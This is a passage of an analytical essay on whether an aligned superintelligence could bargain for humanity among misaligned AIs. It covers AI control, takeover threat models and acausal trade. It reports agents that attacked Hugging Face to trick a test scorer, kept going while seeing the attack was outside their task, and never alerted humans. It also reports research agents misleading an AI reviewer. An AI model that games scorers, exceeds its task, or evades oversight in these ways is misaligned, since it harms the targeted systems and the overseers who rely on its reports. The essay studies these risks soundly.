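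These figures suggest that models behave differently, but not that some are aligned and others aren't. A model that misbehaves in 22% of difficult cases is better than one that misbehaves in 98%, but nobody would trust either to negotiate for humanity. If alignment has to be reliable, neither model is aligned. No major developer has an unblemished record, either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

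### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how copies of a model can behave when they are in contact. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity test and intended each one to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place to leave messages for one another.

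METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of these, most of the agents whose reasons were classified wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

Most of the other 500 agents did not refuse to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined, so at most about 50 held back. Most of the rest of the 500 had probably finished or weren't around at the time. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another carried on with the attack but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a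 real person for access to data because it considered this social engineering.

Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, but none of them did. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing.

METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of a single internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who expects AI systems to be aligned or misaligned together would predict near-unanimity among copies of one model in the same situation. But the copies were reading one another's messages, asking for help and assigning work, so some may have joined because others had. The incident doesn't show how many would have attacked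 if each had faced the choice alone.

The two models may have differed in how readily they joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 (about 10%) of the 1,196 transcripts that the investigators found by searching for use of the board. If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, then about 35 of the 122 took part, or 29%, compared with roughly 62% of the internal model's agents. METR doesn't make this comparison, and it may be misleading because the Sol agents may have been active at different times. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, gives the 5% as a share of activity rather than of agents.

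The copies cooperated extensively but imperfectly. Some agents ended their own attempts at the test so that others could learn from what happened. Others ignored requests to wait, or overwrote another agent's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several started attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages. These failures support the objection to Hubinger that similar minds can still fail to coordinate, although they didn't prevent the attack.

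Choosing the agent that refused as humanity's representative would be a mistake. It was very probably a copy of the same model as hundreds of agents that attacked, and it might have attacked too in another run with slightly different messages. For some AI systems to be aligned while others are not, they must differ in what they reliably do, and one refusal isn't evidence of that.

Shared models also complicated the investigation. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and that one made malicious behaviour look less serious than it was. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. A human who relied on one AI to decide whether another was aligned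 could have the same difficulty if both AIs ran on the same model.

All of this is weak evidence about superintelligences. The agents in the July incident were trying to pass a test, some of them in ways that made little sense even for that purpose, and OpenAI could shut them down. A misaligned superintelligence might behave perfectly until it could win. Today's models behave very differently from one another, but superintelligences with different goals could all behave equally well, and nobody would know from watching them whether some were aligned and others were not.

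## Whether one aligned superintelligence would already prevent a hostile coalition

According to the safety premise, a world with one aligned superintelligence would rarely contain a hostile coalition. The aligned system might help align the others, stop people from building more misaligned ones, or protect humans from those that already exist. The premise holds if any one of these methods works. A supporter of representation therefore has to point to worlds in which all of them fail.

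### Aligning the other systems

Whoever had aligned one superintelligence could try the same method on the next, with the first one helping as a superhuman researcher. AIs can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, power seeking and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, trained the target model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The researchers did not let agents train the target to imitate a stronger model, and they discarded any method that left the target clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following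 instructions.

Each method's score was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that it covered, combined over three to five public tests by a geometric mean. A method that covered 80% of the distance on two tests and none on a third would score 0, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. Anthropic reports that the agents covered between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. For all ten kinds, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

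For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents covered 85% of the distance, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

That last comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The 85% is the best result from a long series of attempts, more than 150 in one run, while the 20% is the average for six people's ideas, which they had no chance to revise. Anthropic also says that its best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, and they point out that taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result.

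Another of their experiments is closer to what an aligned superintelligence would have to do, because the AI doing the aligning was slightly weaker than its target. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general capability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The researchers gave Sonnet an early version of Opus, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training, and asked it to improve all ten kinds of behaviour together. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and covered 65% of the distance, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet had chosen it using the same kind of audit that produced the score, which gave it an advantage over the released model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker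 one's supervision.

Critics of representation can take some encouragement from this. Developers have little reason to refuse a method that needs 2,400 examples and barely affects the model's other abilities. If aligning a superintelligence took as little effort and affected its abilities as little, most developers would presumably do it.

Nobody knows whether the superintelligence would be aligned. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents could improve only what they had a test for, and when they had only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. The researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They warn that new or very rare kinds of misbehaviour have no tests, and that others may appear only when an AI works on something for days, which makes each attempt at improvement slow. A superintelligence that behaves well until it can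 win would be an example of very rare misbehaviour, since it would misbehave only once.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were harmless resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. The researchers caught them partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that an honest research agent could still lead people to judge wrongly that a new AI is safe. People have to infer from indirect tests how the AI would behave in situations too dangerous to try, then combine many such inferences, several of which may rest on the same assumption. Human judgement about this is unreliable, so training agents to satisfy human reviewers will tend to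 leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

Tests that share an assumption can be much weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and each of five tests wrongly passes a schemer 20% of the time but always passes an honest AI. If the tests fail independently, an AI that passes all five has about a 0.03% chance of being a schemer. If half of each test's failures come from one assumption behind all five, so that a schemer passes all five about 10% of the time, that chance rises to about 9%.

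An aligned superintelligence would be a much better judge than the agents Bowkis and colleagues have in mind, and it would not want to fool its reviewers. But it would still have to persuade the owners of other systems to let it work on them. Chen and colleagues had full control of the models they retrained, but a rival company or government might not hand over its most valuable system to somebody else's AI. A misaligned superintelligence that had escaped its owners would resist retraining to protect its goals. Aligning other systems is therefore a good approach only while they are still being built or are under control.

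### Stopping anyone from building a rival

It would be better if nobody built the misaligned systems at all. Yudkowsky proposes that the first aligned AI perform a pivotal act to stop anyone from building them. The usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. In his exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky says he prefers a simpler and less fraught act, which he declines to name.

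A successful pivotal act would make the safety premise true, because no hostile systems would exist to form a coalition. Christiano nevertheless rejects this approach in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require a laboratory to gain overwhelming hard power and use it only for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano points out that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order. Existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond and how hard it would be to take over the world in secret.

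Christiano prefers ordinary political influence. Restricting dangerous AI by agreement would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still considers it more likely than Yudkowsky considers human survival. In the same post, he writes that countries have often failed at this sort of coordination even when the stakes were unmistakable and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

An agreement also has to keep working. Suppose a treaty leaves a 3% chance each year that somebody will build a misaligned superintelligence anyway. After 20 years, the chance that this has happened is 46%. The aligned system could reduce the yearly risk by helping inspectors find secret laboratories, but any remaining risk would still accumulate.

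Both methods depend on acting early. A pivotal act requires overwhelming power, so it might prevent a multipolar world but can't rescue people from one that already exists. A treaty against building dangerous systems doesn't cover those already running. And an obedient AI would carry out a pivotal act only if its principals ordered it to, and they might not if they thought it would start a war.

### Defending people and copying the rival's strategy

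Humans might keep their share of the world without getting rid of misaligned systems, if an aligned system can do for humans whatever a misaligned one does for itself. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines this possibility. The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

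Christiano imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and equally good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99%. The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent one. The humans don't need to know yet what they want to do with the influence, as long as they can decide later.

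He lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important is failing to solve alignment, which leaves humans with no AI they can trust to copy the strategy for them. Even if alignment is solved, a misaligned AI could release an engineered plague, and humans couldn't threaten it in the same way because disease doesn't affect an AI. It could also use persuasion. If the aligned AI takes its goals from what people want, an enemy can redirect it by changing what they want.

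Threats are another difficulty. Christiano considers a world in which agents with one set of values hold 99% of the power and agents with another hold 1%. The 1% may be able to demand half of everything by threatening to destroy the world, a strategy the majority can't copy. He says he could imagine this being a big deal, but has no strong view.

Humans also want things other than future influence. If the AI spends its entire 1% on gaining influence and humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it, the AI accounts for about 9% of that spending. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that humans could tolerate and perhaps recover by taxing savers.

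He concludes that the assumption is close enough to the truth to reason with, though it isn't really true. He adds that a large human majority needn't copy a bad strategy, since it could stop the minority from carrying it out.

This reassurance depends on humans starting with the majority. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post for his newsletter, agreed that humans with 99% of resources and a solution to alignment would probably keep them, but was a little confused about how they would get there. He usually worries that people will deploy misaligned AIs because they haven't solved alignment, and that those AIs will get most of the resources. He could imagine the 99% case if people had mostly solved alignment and misaligned systems came only from accidents or malicious builders. Under the assumption, an aligned superintelligence that starts with 10% could keep that share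 by copying what the others do, and 10% might be plenty. But its position is much worse because the others hold the majority and can stop it.

Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments. An AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, which misaligned AIs can exploit. Users may also reject some good strategies because they are too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that users can give a broad instruction, such as gaining influence that they can use later, without understanding each step. That helps if people are willing to leave the steps to the AI, but they would then be trusting it about as much as they would have to trust a representative.

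Copying also works badly when attack and defence require different things. Someone who wants to kill everyone with a virus has to design one that works, but preventing this requires protecting billions of people against every virus that might work, and learning how the attacker designed his doesn't protect them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-meaning AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones because attacking is easier than defending, humans wouldn't trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what was necessary, and the defenders' resources would be limited. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remedies he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on a friendly AGI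 that humans can't correct.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* is less certain about who would win, but points to a structural advantage for the attacker, because success in any one domain sufficient for takeover defeats the whole defence. If there are five such domains, for example biology, computer networks and nuclear weapons, and the defence in each holds 80% of the time, all five hold together only 33% of the time. The post recommends several layers of defence in each domain, so that an attack must get through all of them. Three independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks let through 0.8%, which raises the chance that all five domains hold to 96%. The extra layers give no protection against a single trick that gets past all three.

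The same post gives one reason for optimism, which is that early misaligned AIs may attack before they are strong enough to win. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it could prefer a slim chance of taking over to none, and some AIs may overestimate their chances. Defenders would then face weak attacks first and learn from them, and an aligned superintelligence would have to deal only with the misaligned AIs that were more patient or better hidden. Still, the post concludes that people might face an existential threat even after solving the technical problem of alignment.

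Christiano suggests that aligned systems could use up the "free energy" by repairing security flaws and taking the most profitable business. This would make it hard for a newly escaped AI to grow quickly. It would also offer less protection against an AI that grew at the same time as the aligned ones, because that AI would already have taken its share.

A defence that holds for years may not hold indefinitely. Joe Carlsmith, who has lectured on competition after AGI, worries that even if people have solved alignment, good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. An aligned system that set aside land for people to live on would fall slightly behind one that covered everything with power stations. If two systems started out equal and one grew 5% a year while the other grew 4%, the faster one would be about 2.6 times as large after a century.

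### What a negotiator could add

All three methods can fail in the same world. The misaligned systems are already running and out of their owners' control, no one has the power for a pivotal act, and the aligned system might or might not be able to defend people. Seth Herd, a commenter on the post about offence and defence, suspects that such a world can't last and that probably only preventing the spread of AGI or a benevolent takeover works in the long run. Bargaining is an alternative if the misaligned systems also have something to lose from a war.

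Suppose the world is worth 100 units and a war would destroy 20 of them. The aligned system would win the war 60% of the time, and the winner would take whatever is left. Fighting is then worth 48 units to the aligned side (60% of 80) and 32 to the hostile side. Both would prefer any deal that gave the aligned side between 48 and 68 units, because peace saves the 20 units a war would destroy.

The deal matters even more to people who would die if their side lost. It could raise their chance of survival from 60% to nearly 100% if the hostile side kept its word. If the aligned system had a 98% chance of winning, the gain would be at most two percentage points. Representation therefore helps most when the aligned system's defence is uncertain.

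An aligned peer can also get a hearing more easily than humans can. One essay making the common-sense case for misaligned AGIs allying against humans attributes exclusion mostly to how quickly parties can talk to each other. Its example is a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to set two industrial nations against each other by making each a reasonable offer. But the nations' representatives meet each other far more often than they meet him, and they share a history he knows nothing about. They use his scheme against each other in their own quarrels until everybody knows about it, then make each other better offers than he could and cheat him together.

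A reader objected that the colonial powers spent much of their time fighting each other, and that a tribe's choice of ally seems to have made a real difference to how it fared. The essayist asked how often the colonised had ended up better off as a result. The colonial comparison doesn't apply to a superintelligent representative, because it could meet the others as often as they met each other and would know as much about them. The others could still leave it out of a coalition if two of them were strong enough to win without it.

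### Would partly aligned systems join forces?

The commenter who had suggested an empowerment-maximising AI under Drexler's proposal argued that the aligned side would attract allies. Misaligned AIs that want power for themselves are also misaligned with each other. Partly aligned AIs each share some human goals, so they would naturally form a coalition around those goals, and the rest would form a rival coalition held together only by necessity. The AIs could find suitable partners through cryptographic proofs that show something about a system's goals without revealing the rest of its code. So even partial success at aligning a few systems might start a coalition that drew in others, and their separate errors might partly cancel.

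His historical model was the Second World War, with democracies whose governments were closer to their own people fighting an alliance of convenience. If the unaligned coalition won, he expected it to split until one member remained. Another reader objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did most to win the war in Europe, and that democracies trade happily with autocracies today. The commenter acknowledged that the Soviet Union had begun on the Axis side and that coalitions are never pure. His example therefore supports the weaker claim that a system with quite different values can end up fighting alongside the aligned ones.

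Yudkowsky replied that AIs able to predict one another can cooperate even if their goals differ, as long as those goals aren't exact opposites. The commenter countered that two AIs that want to rebuild the universe in different ways are playing a zero-sum game, where anything one gains the other loses.

Another participant in the discussion showed that two AIs competing for the universe are not in a zero-sum game if humans could still shut them down. Suppose each AI values controlling the universe at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If the two get rid of humanity and toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected value of 0.5. If they fail to cooperate and humans switch both of them off, each gets 0. Cooperating therefore makes both better off by 0.5, which is impossible in a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss.

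The commenter then said that he was treating humans as one more player, no more likely to be left out than anyone else, and wasn't imagining them with an off switch. That would be reasonable if humans had power to contribute and the AIs could predict them. An aligned superintelligence gives humans both. He also predicted that the winners would eventually turn on one another, but that wouldn't help people who died before then.

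Even a victory for the partly aligned coalition might not save humanity. Suppose one member wants as much happiness as possible, another wants art and science to flourish, and a third wants to preserve human history. They could agree to fill the galaxy with happy machine minds that make art, do science, and keep an archive of human history. Every member would get something that people value, but none would have a reason to keep any people alive. One reader raised this worry when he said that he might merely like a little of what the AIs built.

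A member that did care about living people could change the outcome. Keeping one planet habitable would take very little of the resources of a coalition that controlled a galaxy, so the others should agree to it in return for a modest concession elsewhere. This may be the most useful thing a representative could do in a friendly coalition. But the representative needs something to trade, and whether it has anything depends on whether the others need its support.

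### Three systems

Suppose three superintelligences have power that adds up to 100, and any coalition with more than half can overrule the rest. The aligned system has 10, and two misaligned ones, B and C, have 45 each. None can win alone, but any two can, because the smallest pair has 55. The aligned system's support is therefore worth as much to B as C's, although C is four and a half times as strong.

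That doesn't guarantee it a place on the winning side. B and C might agree to split everything 50-50. The aligned system could then offer B 70 to change sides, keeping 30 for humans, and C could respond by offering the aligned system 40. Any division can be upset this way, because at least one member gets a positive share and the other two could do better by splitting everything between themselves. A good negotiator might do very well, but the bargaining might also stop just after B and C had made a deal.

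If the aligned system helps B defeat C, it is left alone with a misaligned partner that has 45 to its 10, and B can then break the agreement. B might even prefer the aligned system as a partner because C would be harder to betray. The aligned system would have to insist on something B couldn't undo afterwards, such as a jointly designed successor built to serve both of them.

The aligned system might do better to keep both rivals in place. If B conquered it and absorbed its power, B would have 55 and could defeat C, so C has a strong reason to defend the aligned system. B has the same reason to defend it against C. But B and C could instead agree to take 5 each, which would leave them level at 50. Prussia, Russia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in a similar way in the eighteenth century.

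Now suppose that the aligned system still has 10, but B has 60 and C has 30. B can overrule the other two, which have only 40 between them, so it needn't offer them anything. The aligned system is as strong, loyal and good at negotiating as before, but its support can no longer change the outcome. It would need more than 30 for an alliance with C to outweigh B. Anything it had gained earlier by taking up opportunities or strengthening its defences would count towards that.

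The rule that whoever has more than half wins is crude. Where attack is much easier than defence, a system with 10 might be able to destroy everybody, so B would have to take it seriously despite having 60. A misaligned system with 10 could make that threat, but an aligned one could hardly threaten to destroy the people it was trying to protect. If the aligned system has 60, it can win without allies, and the critic is right that humans have little need for a negotiator.

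## Whether aligned AIs in other possible worlds could act for this one

If nobody in a world has solved alignment, that world has no aligned system, weak or strong, to bargain for its humans. Some writers hope that an aligned AI in another world, where people did solve it, could help. The aligned AI and the hostile coalition would then be in different worlds, so it would no longer matter that an aligned superintelligence tends to prevent hostile coalitions around it. This is the only version of the representation proposal that completely avoids the safety premise.

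The other worlds could be of two kinds. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. People in some branches that split from ours may have built an aligned superintelligence. Or the universe may be so large that civilisations much like ours exist too far away for any signal to reach us. In both cases nothing can pass between the worlds, so any cooperation would have to be acausal.

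### Cooperation without contact

Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), explains the idea with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C or D without talking to each other. Each C adds $2 to everybody else's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. The players care only about their own money. They learn from the letter that the organiser picked them because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

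Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D. But if all twenty reason that way, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would each get if everyone sent C. Oesterheld thinks a player should send C, because her choice is evidence of what the other nineteen, who think similarly, will choose. If the probability that each of the others sends C is higher by *d* when she sends C than when she sends D, she can expect 38*d* dollars more from them, which exceeds the $5 she gives up if *d* is above about 13 percentage points. People who count only what an action causes still prefer D, since one player's letter can't change another's.

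Oesterheld applies this to agents scattered across a vast universe. Each can sometimes do a lot to promote what the others value while giving up little itself, and each may reason that if it does so, similar agents elsewhere probably will too.

Soares accepts that a superintelligence might cooperate in this way, but in his 2022 essay with the boxed paperclipper, he warns against mistaking this for friendliness. A paperclipper cooperates with agents whose choices depend on its own because it gets more paperclips that way. It would exploit a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock would "cooperate" whatever the paperclipper did. Humans who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will repay them are in the same position as the rock, so the AI has no reason to repay them.

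So somebody has to give the AI something it wants in exchange. Soares doubts that kind beings in other worlds would do so. They would have countless other uses for their resources, and supporting flourishing civilisations would take fewer resources in worlds that already had an aligned AI than trading with a paperclipper for space.

### What the successful worlds could offer

In the LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replies that Soares dismissed the idea without addressing its strongest form. Matolcsi proposes that people in successful worlds run many simulations of societies about to build AGI, good enough to fool a young AGI, and watch what each unaligned AI does when it takes over its simulated world. To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs, otherwise leave the humans alone, and rewrite itself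 so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

An AI that has really taken over a world cannot rule out that it is being tested. If it assigns probability *p* to being tested, then by sparing the humans it gains 10*p* planets on average and gives up 1 − *p*. A paperclipper should therefore spare them whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

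In Soares's example, the human with the key to the box had to judge the AI's promise by herself. In Matolcsi's scheme, the successful worlds have an aligned superintelligence to check whether the AI has bound itself and its successors. The AI has to guess what its judges want, but throughout its training it practised predicting what people will reward. Matolcsi also asks only that people stay alive and free on one planet, which is much less than the half of the universe in Soares's example.

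Matolcsi says the scheme is basically acausal trade, described more concretely. Several commenters thought the simulations were a distraction, since an AI that reasons well about such trades only needs to predict that successful worlds will give something in return. He keeps the simulations because some AIs might take the possibility of being in one more seriously than a trade with another universe.

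### The budget

Suppose that a fraction *q* of worlds solve alignment, and that each of these spends a share *s* of its resources on payments. The payments add up to *s* × *q*, counting one world's resources as 1, and there are 1 − *q* failed worlds to divide them among. Each failed world can therefore be offered

*s* × *q*/(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.1 and *s* is 1%, each world that fails gets about 0.11% of one world's resources. Out of a hundred worlds, ten succeed and each spends 1% of its resources. Together they spend a tenth of one world's resources, which the other ninety divide.

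The AI could give up far less. If it leaves Earth alone, it loses a planet and has to build its first factories elsewhere, which may delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves permanently out of reach each year. Allowing for aliens who might settle some of the rest, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the universe it could have reached. The table uses that upper figure and assumes that successful worlds spend 1%.

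| Worlds that succeed | Offer to each failed world | Delay it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 million years |
| 10% | 0.11% | 110,000 years |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 part in a million | 100 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 100 million | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 part in a trillion | 50 minutes |

If 10% of worlds solve alignment, those worlds could make up for a year's delay by giving up about one part in eleven million of what they own. The scheme can work even on quite pessimistic views about alignment, as long as a reasonable number of worlds succeed.

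The last column may make the scheme look better than it is. A commenter, habryka, thinks an AI would give up much more than a planet by leaving humans alive, because somebody might build a rival AI or an asteroid might hit during the delay. Greenblatt agreed with most of the post but added that the loss would be much larger if several AIs were racing one another. A hostile coalition whose members don't fully trust each other may be in that position.

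### How many worlds succeed

In the discussion below *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares mostly disputed *q*. Someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of solving alignment need not think that 20% of branches solve it, because branches may succeed or fail together, like the twenty AIs in one world.

If branches tend to succeed or fail together, the successful ones can have far less to offer the failed ones, even if the average success rate stays the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and 99.9% of branches succeed, and a 90% chance that it is hard and only one branch in a trillion does. The average success rate is still about 10%. But nearly all the failed branches are in the hard case, where successful branches that spend 1% of their resources can offer only one part in 100 trillion, enough to cover about half a minute of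 delay. An AI that didn't yet know which case it was in might still accept, because the easy case might be the real one, and that is a reason to hope it decides before finding out.

Soares illustrated how bad the odds could be by supposing that success required 75 independent quantum events, each as likely as a coin toss, to go our way. About one branch in 38 billion trillion would then succeed, and its people would struggle to obtain even a single star for people in the failed branches by giving everything they had.

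Greenblatt replied that a success rate of 2^−75 is far too low, using Soares's own career as an example. Soares presumably thinks his work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by at least one in ten billion, or he would do something else. Whether he was born depended on a little quantum randomness about 35 years earlier, so branches that split off then must differ in their chances of avoiding a takeover by at least that much. Greenblatt admitted that a success rate of one in ten billion would still make trading difficult, and the last row of the table shows the same.

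Soares granted that 75 coin tosses would very probably be enough to save humanity if one could start 50 years back, because different people would be born. He had meant the figure for people at the very end, who can already hear the AI's factories coming, and was unsure whether it applied to the present. But he pointed out that branches that split off earlier contain more survivors, who have less connection to us and many more lost worlds to choose between.

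### An insurance pool

Greenblatt also suggested that species might insure each other even if they aren't branches of one history. Imagine three planets whose inhabitants each have a 50% chance of losing control to AI, independently of the others. Before they know how things will turn out, they would all like an agreement that any planet that succeeds gives the AIs on the others something they want in return for sparing their people. Everyone then survives unless all three planets fail, so each population's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. They can't meet to make this agreement, but each can reason that the others are in the same situation and will make the same decision.

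Soares replied that nobody shares a cancer insurance policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a visible tumour. The smoker has to rely on charity, and Soares thinks humanity's incompetence is about as visible as the tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten. They disagree partly about whether a successful civilisation should honour an agreement it would have made when it knew less, and decision theorists have not settled the question.

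If the three planets fail for the same reason, the pool gives them nothing, because there is a 50% chance that they all fail and none is left to help the others. Soares suspected that failures in any pool that would accept us are highly correlated. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of civilisations as competent as ours would fail. Even a success rate of 0.1% would cover about a thousand years of delay on the table's assumptions, so Greenblatt's estimate needs to be only roughly right.

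### Whether the winners would pay

Matolcsi worried that the survivors, who would be rich and safe, might become less willing to give up planets to save strangers. A person who now fears for her family would gladly give up ten distant planets to save one Earth, but after a million years of safety she might think that ten planets of happy people are worth more than one. Matolcsi therefore wanted to commit himself in advance.

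Wei Dai doubted that anyone can commit to the scheme, because nothing people do today would bind what they become after superintelligence, just as a child who vows to spend all his future money on comic books will ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it cost one part in 100 million of his wealth. Another commenter, Buck, advised against committing, because bargains of this kind could be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. He would promise only to think carefully about it after superintelligence.

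Oesterheld had given related advice seven years earlier. People today know little about what agents in other worlds value, so he recommends making sure that our descendants, who will be smarter and better at finding out, do the cooperating. He writes that the most important step may be to ensure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

This advice assumes that we will have descendants and that they or their AIs will listen to us, so it is mainly for worlds that succeed. It might also help in a world that fails, if teaching an AI to reason well about such bargains is easier than giving it human values. An AI that had learned only the reasoning would at least understand the offer from the successful worlds.

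### Whether the misaligned AI would accept

The AI would be compensated in a universe it will never see. A paperclipper that wants as many paperclips as possible anywhere would value this, but an AI that cares only about its own region or wants something specific done with Earth would not. Matolcsi also lists AIs whose wishes are too horrible for decent people to grant.

Other bidders may want the same planet. Soares imagines an AI in another failed branch offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in this branch turns its last planet into staples. Matolcsi thinks humans would usually win such auctions, because an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up several for one, while many people would give up several planets for Earth.

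Lucius Bushnaq objected to the simulations themselves. AIs that have conquered their worlds can also simulate young AIs, and if humans hardly ever win, they have far more resources to do so than humans. An AI's younger self could then be confident that it was in a world where it could do as it liked. Bushnaq also thought a sensible AI should care about how often humans win and how much they give in return, not about the number of simulations. He didn't know whether that would get humanity an hour or a billion years.

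The AI might also ignore the offer. Matolcsi lists this as one way the plan could fail, imagining an AI that refuses to give up a tangible planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. Many politically shrewd people would react the same way. There is some evidence on the other side in a 2026 analysis by Redwood Research, which describes it as "worryingly likely" that distant parties could influence AIs that care about being rewarded, for instance by promising to reward them afterwards. Those parties include hostile governments and misaligned AIs that have already taken over, so an AI open to offers from kind strangers would be open to theirs too.

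Even an AI that accepted the offer might kill a great many people first. While it is still fighting for control, it would value a slightly better chance of winning the universe more than ten planets, so the offer would not stop it from using weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt added that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover, when it may still be poor at predicting what distant worlds will do.

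Soares had argued that successful worlds could not work out which AIs really arise elsewhere, and would waste nearly all their payments on AIs that never existed. While drawing up a bet with him, Matolcsi convinced him that this didn't matter as long as an AI couldn't tell whether it was simulated. Soares then accepted that the chance of rescue by aliens honouring a bargain was not vanishingly small. He still expects any future we get that way to be weird rather than nice, since most aliens who bought us would do so for their own reasons.

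He also thinks that distant well-wishers could re-create the lost people in their own simulations and keep the resources they would have given the AI. This would be the better option for anyone who regards an exact copy as the same person, but anyone who wants the people on this Earth to go on living would still need the AI to receive those resources.

### Where the presupposition went

The requirement premise still holds. Unless somebody builds a reliably aligned superintelligence, no one can check the AI's promise or reward it. The scheme only changes who has to build one. If *q* is zero, the offer is zero, whatever the share *s*.

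Moving the requirement for solved alignment to another world does make a difference, because a world that failed completely could still benefit. Under the dilemma, representation was unavailable in the worlds that needed it. But the distant AI is a strange sort of representative. It resembles someone in another town who offers a reward for the safe return of hostages, hoping the kidnappers will guess that the offer exists. It cannot hear or answer the proposals of the coalition here, and it takes its instructions from other people. At most it could get us the Earth, while the misaligned AI here got the rest of the reachable universe.

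The scheme also gives people little to do differently now. habryka said the trades multiply the value of succeeding at alignment but cannot replace that success. Matolcsi wrote his post mainly to leave evidence for a future AI that civilisations like ours mean to pay. He believed a decision here to pay would be partly responsible for our rescue, since similar people elsewhere would be making the same decision. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning house and says he would do the same if he were big and strong.
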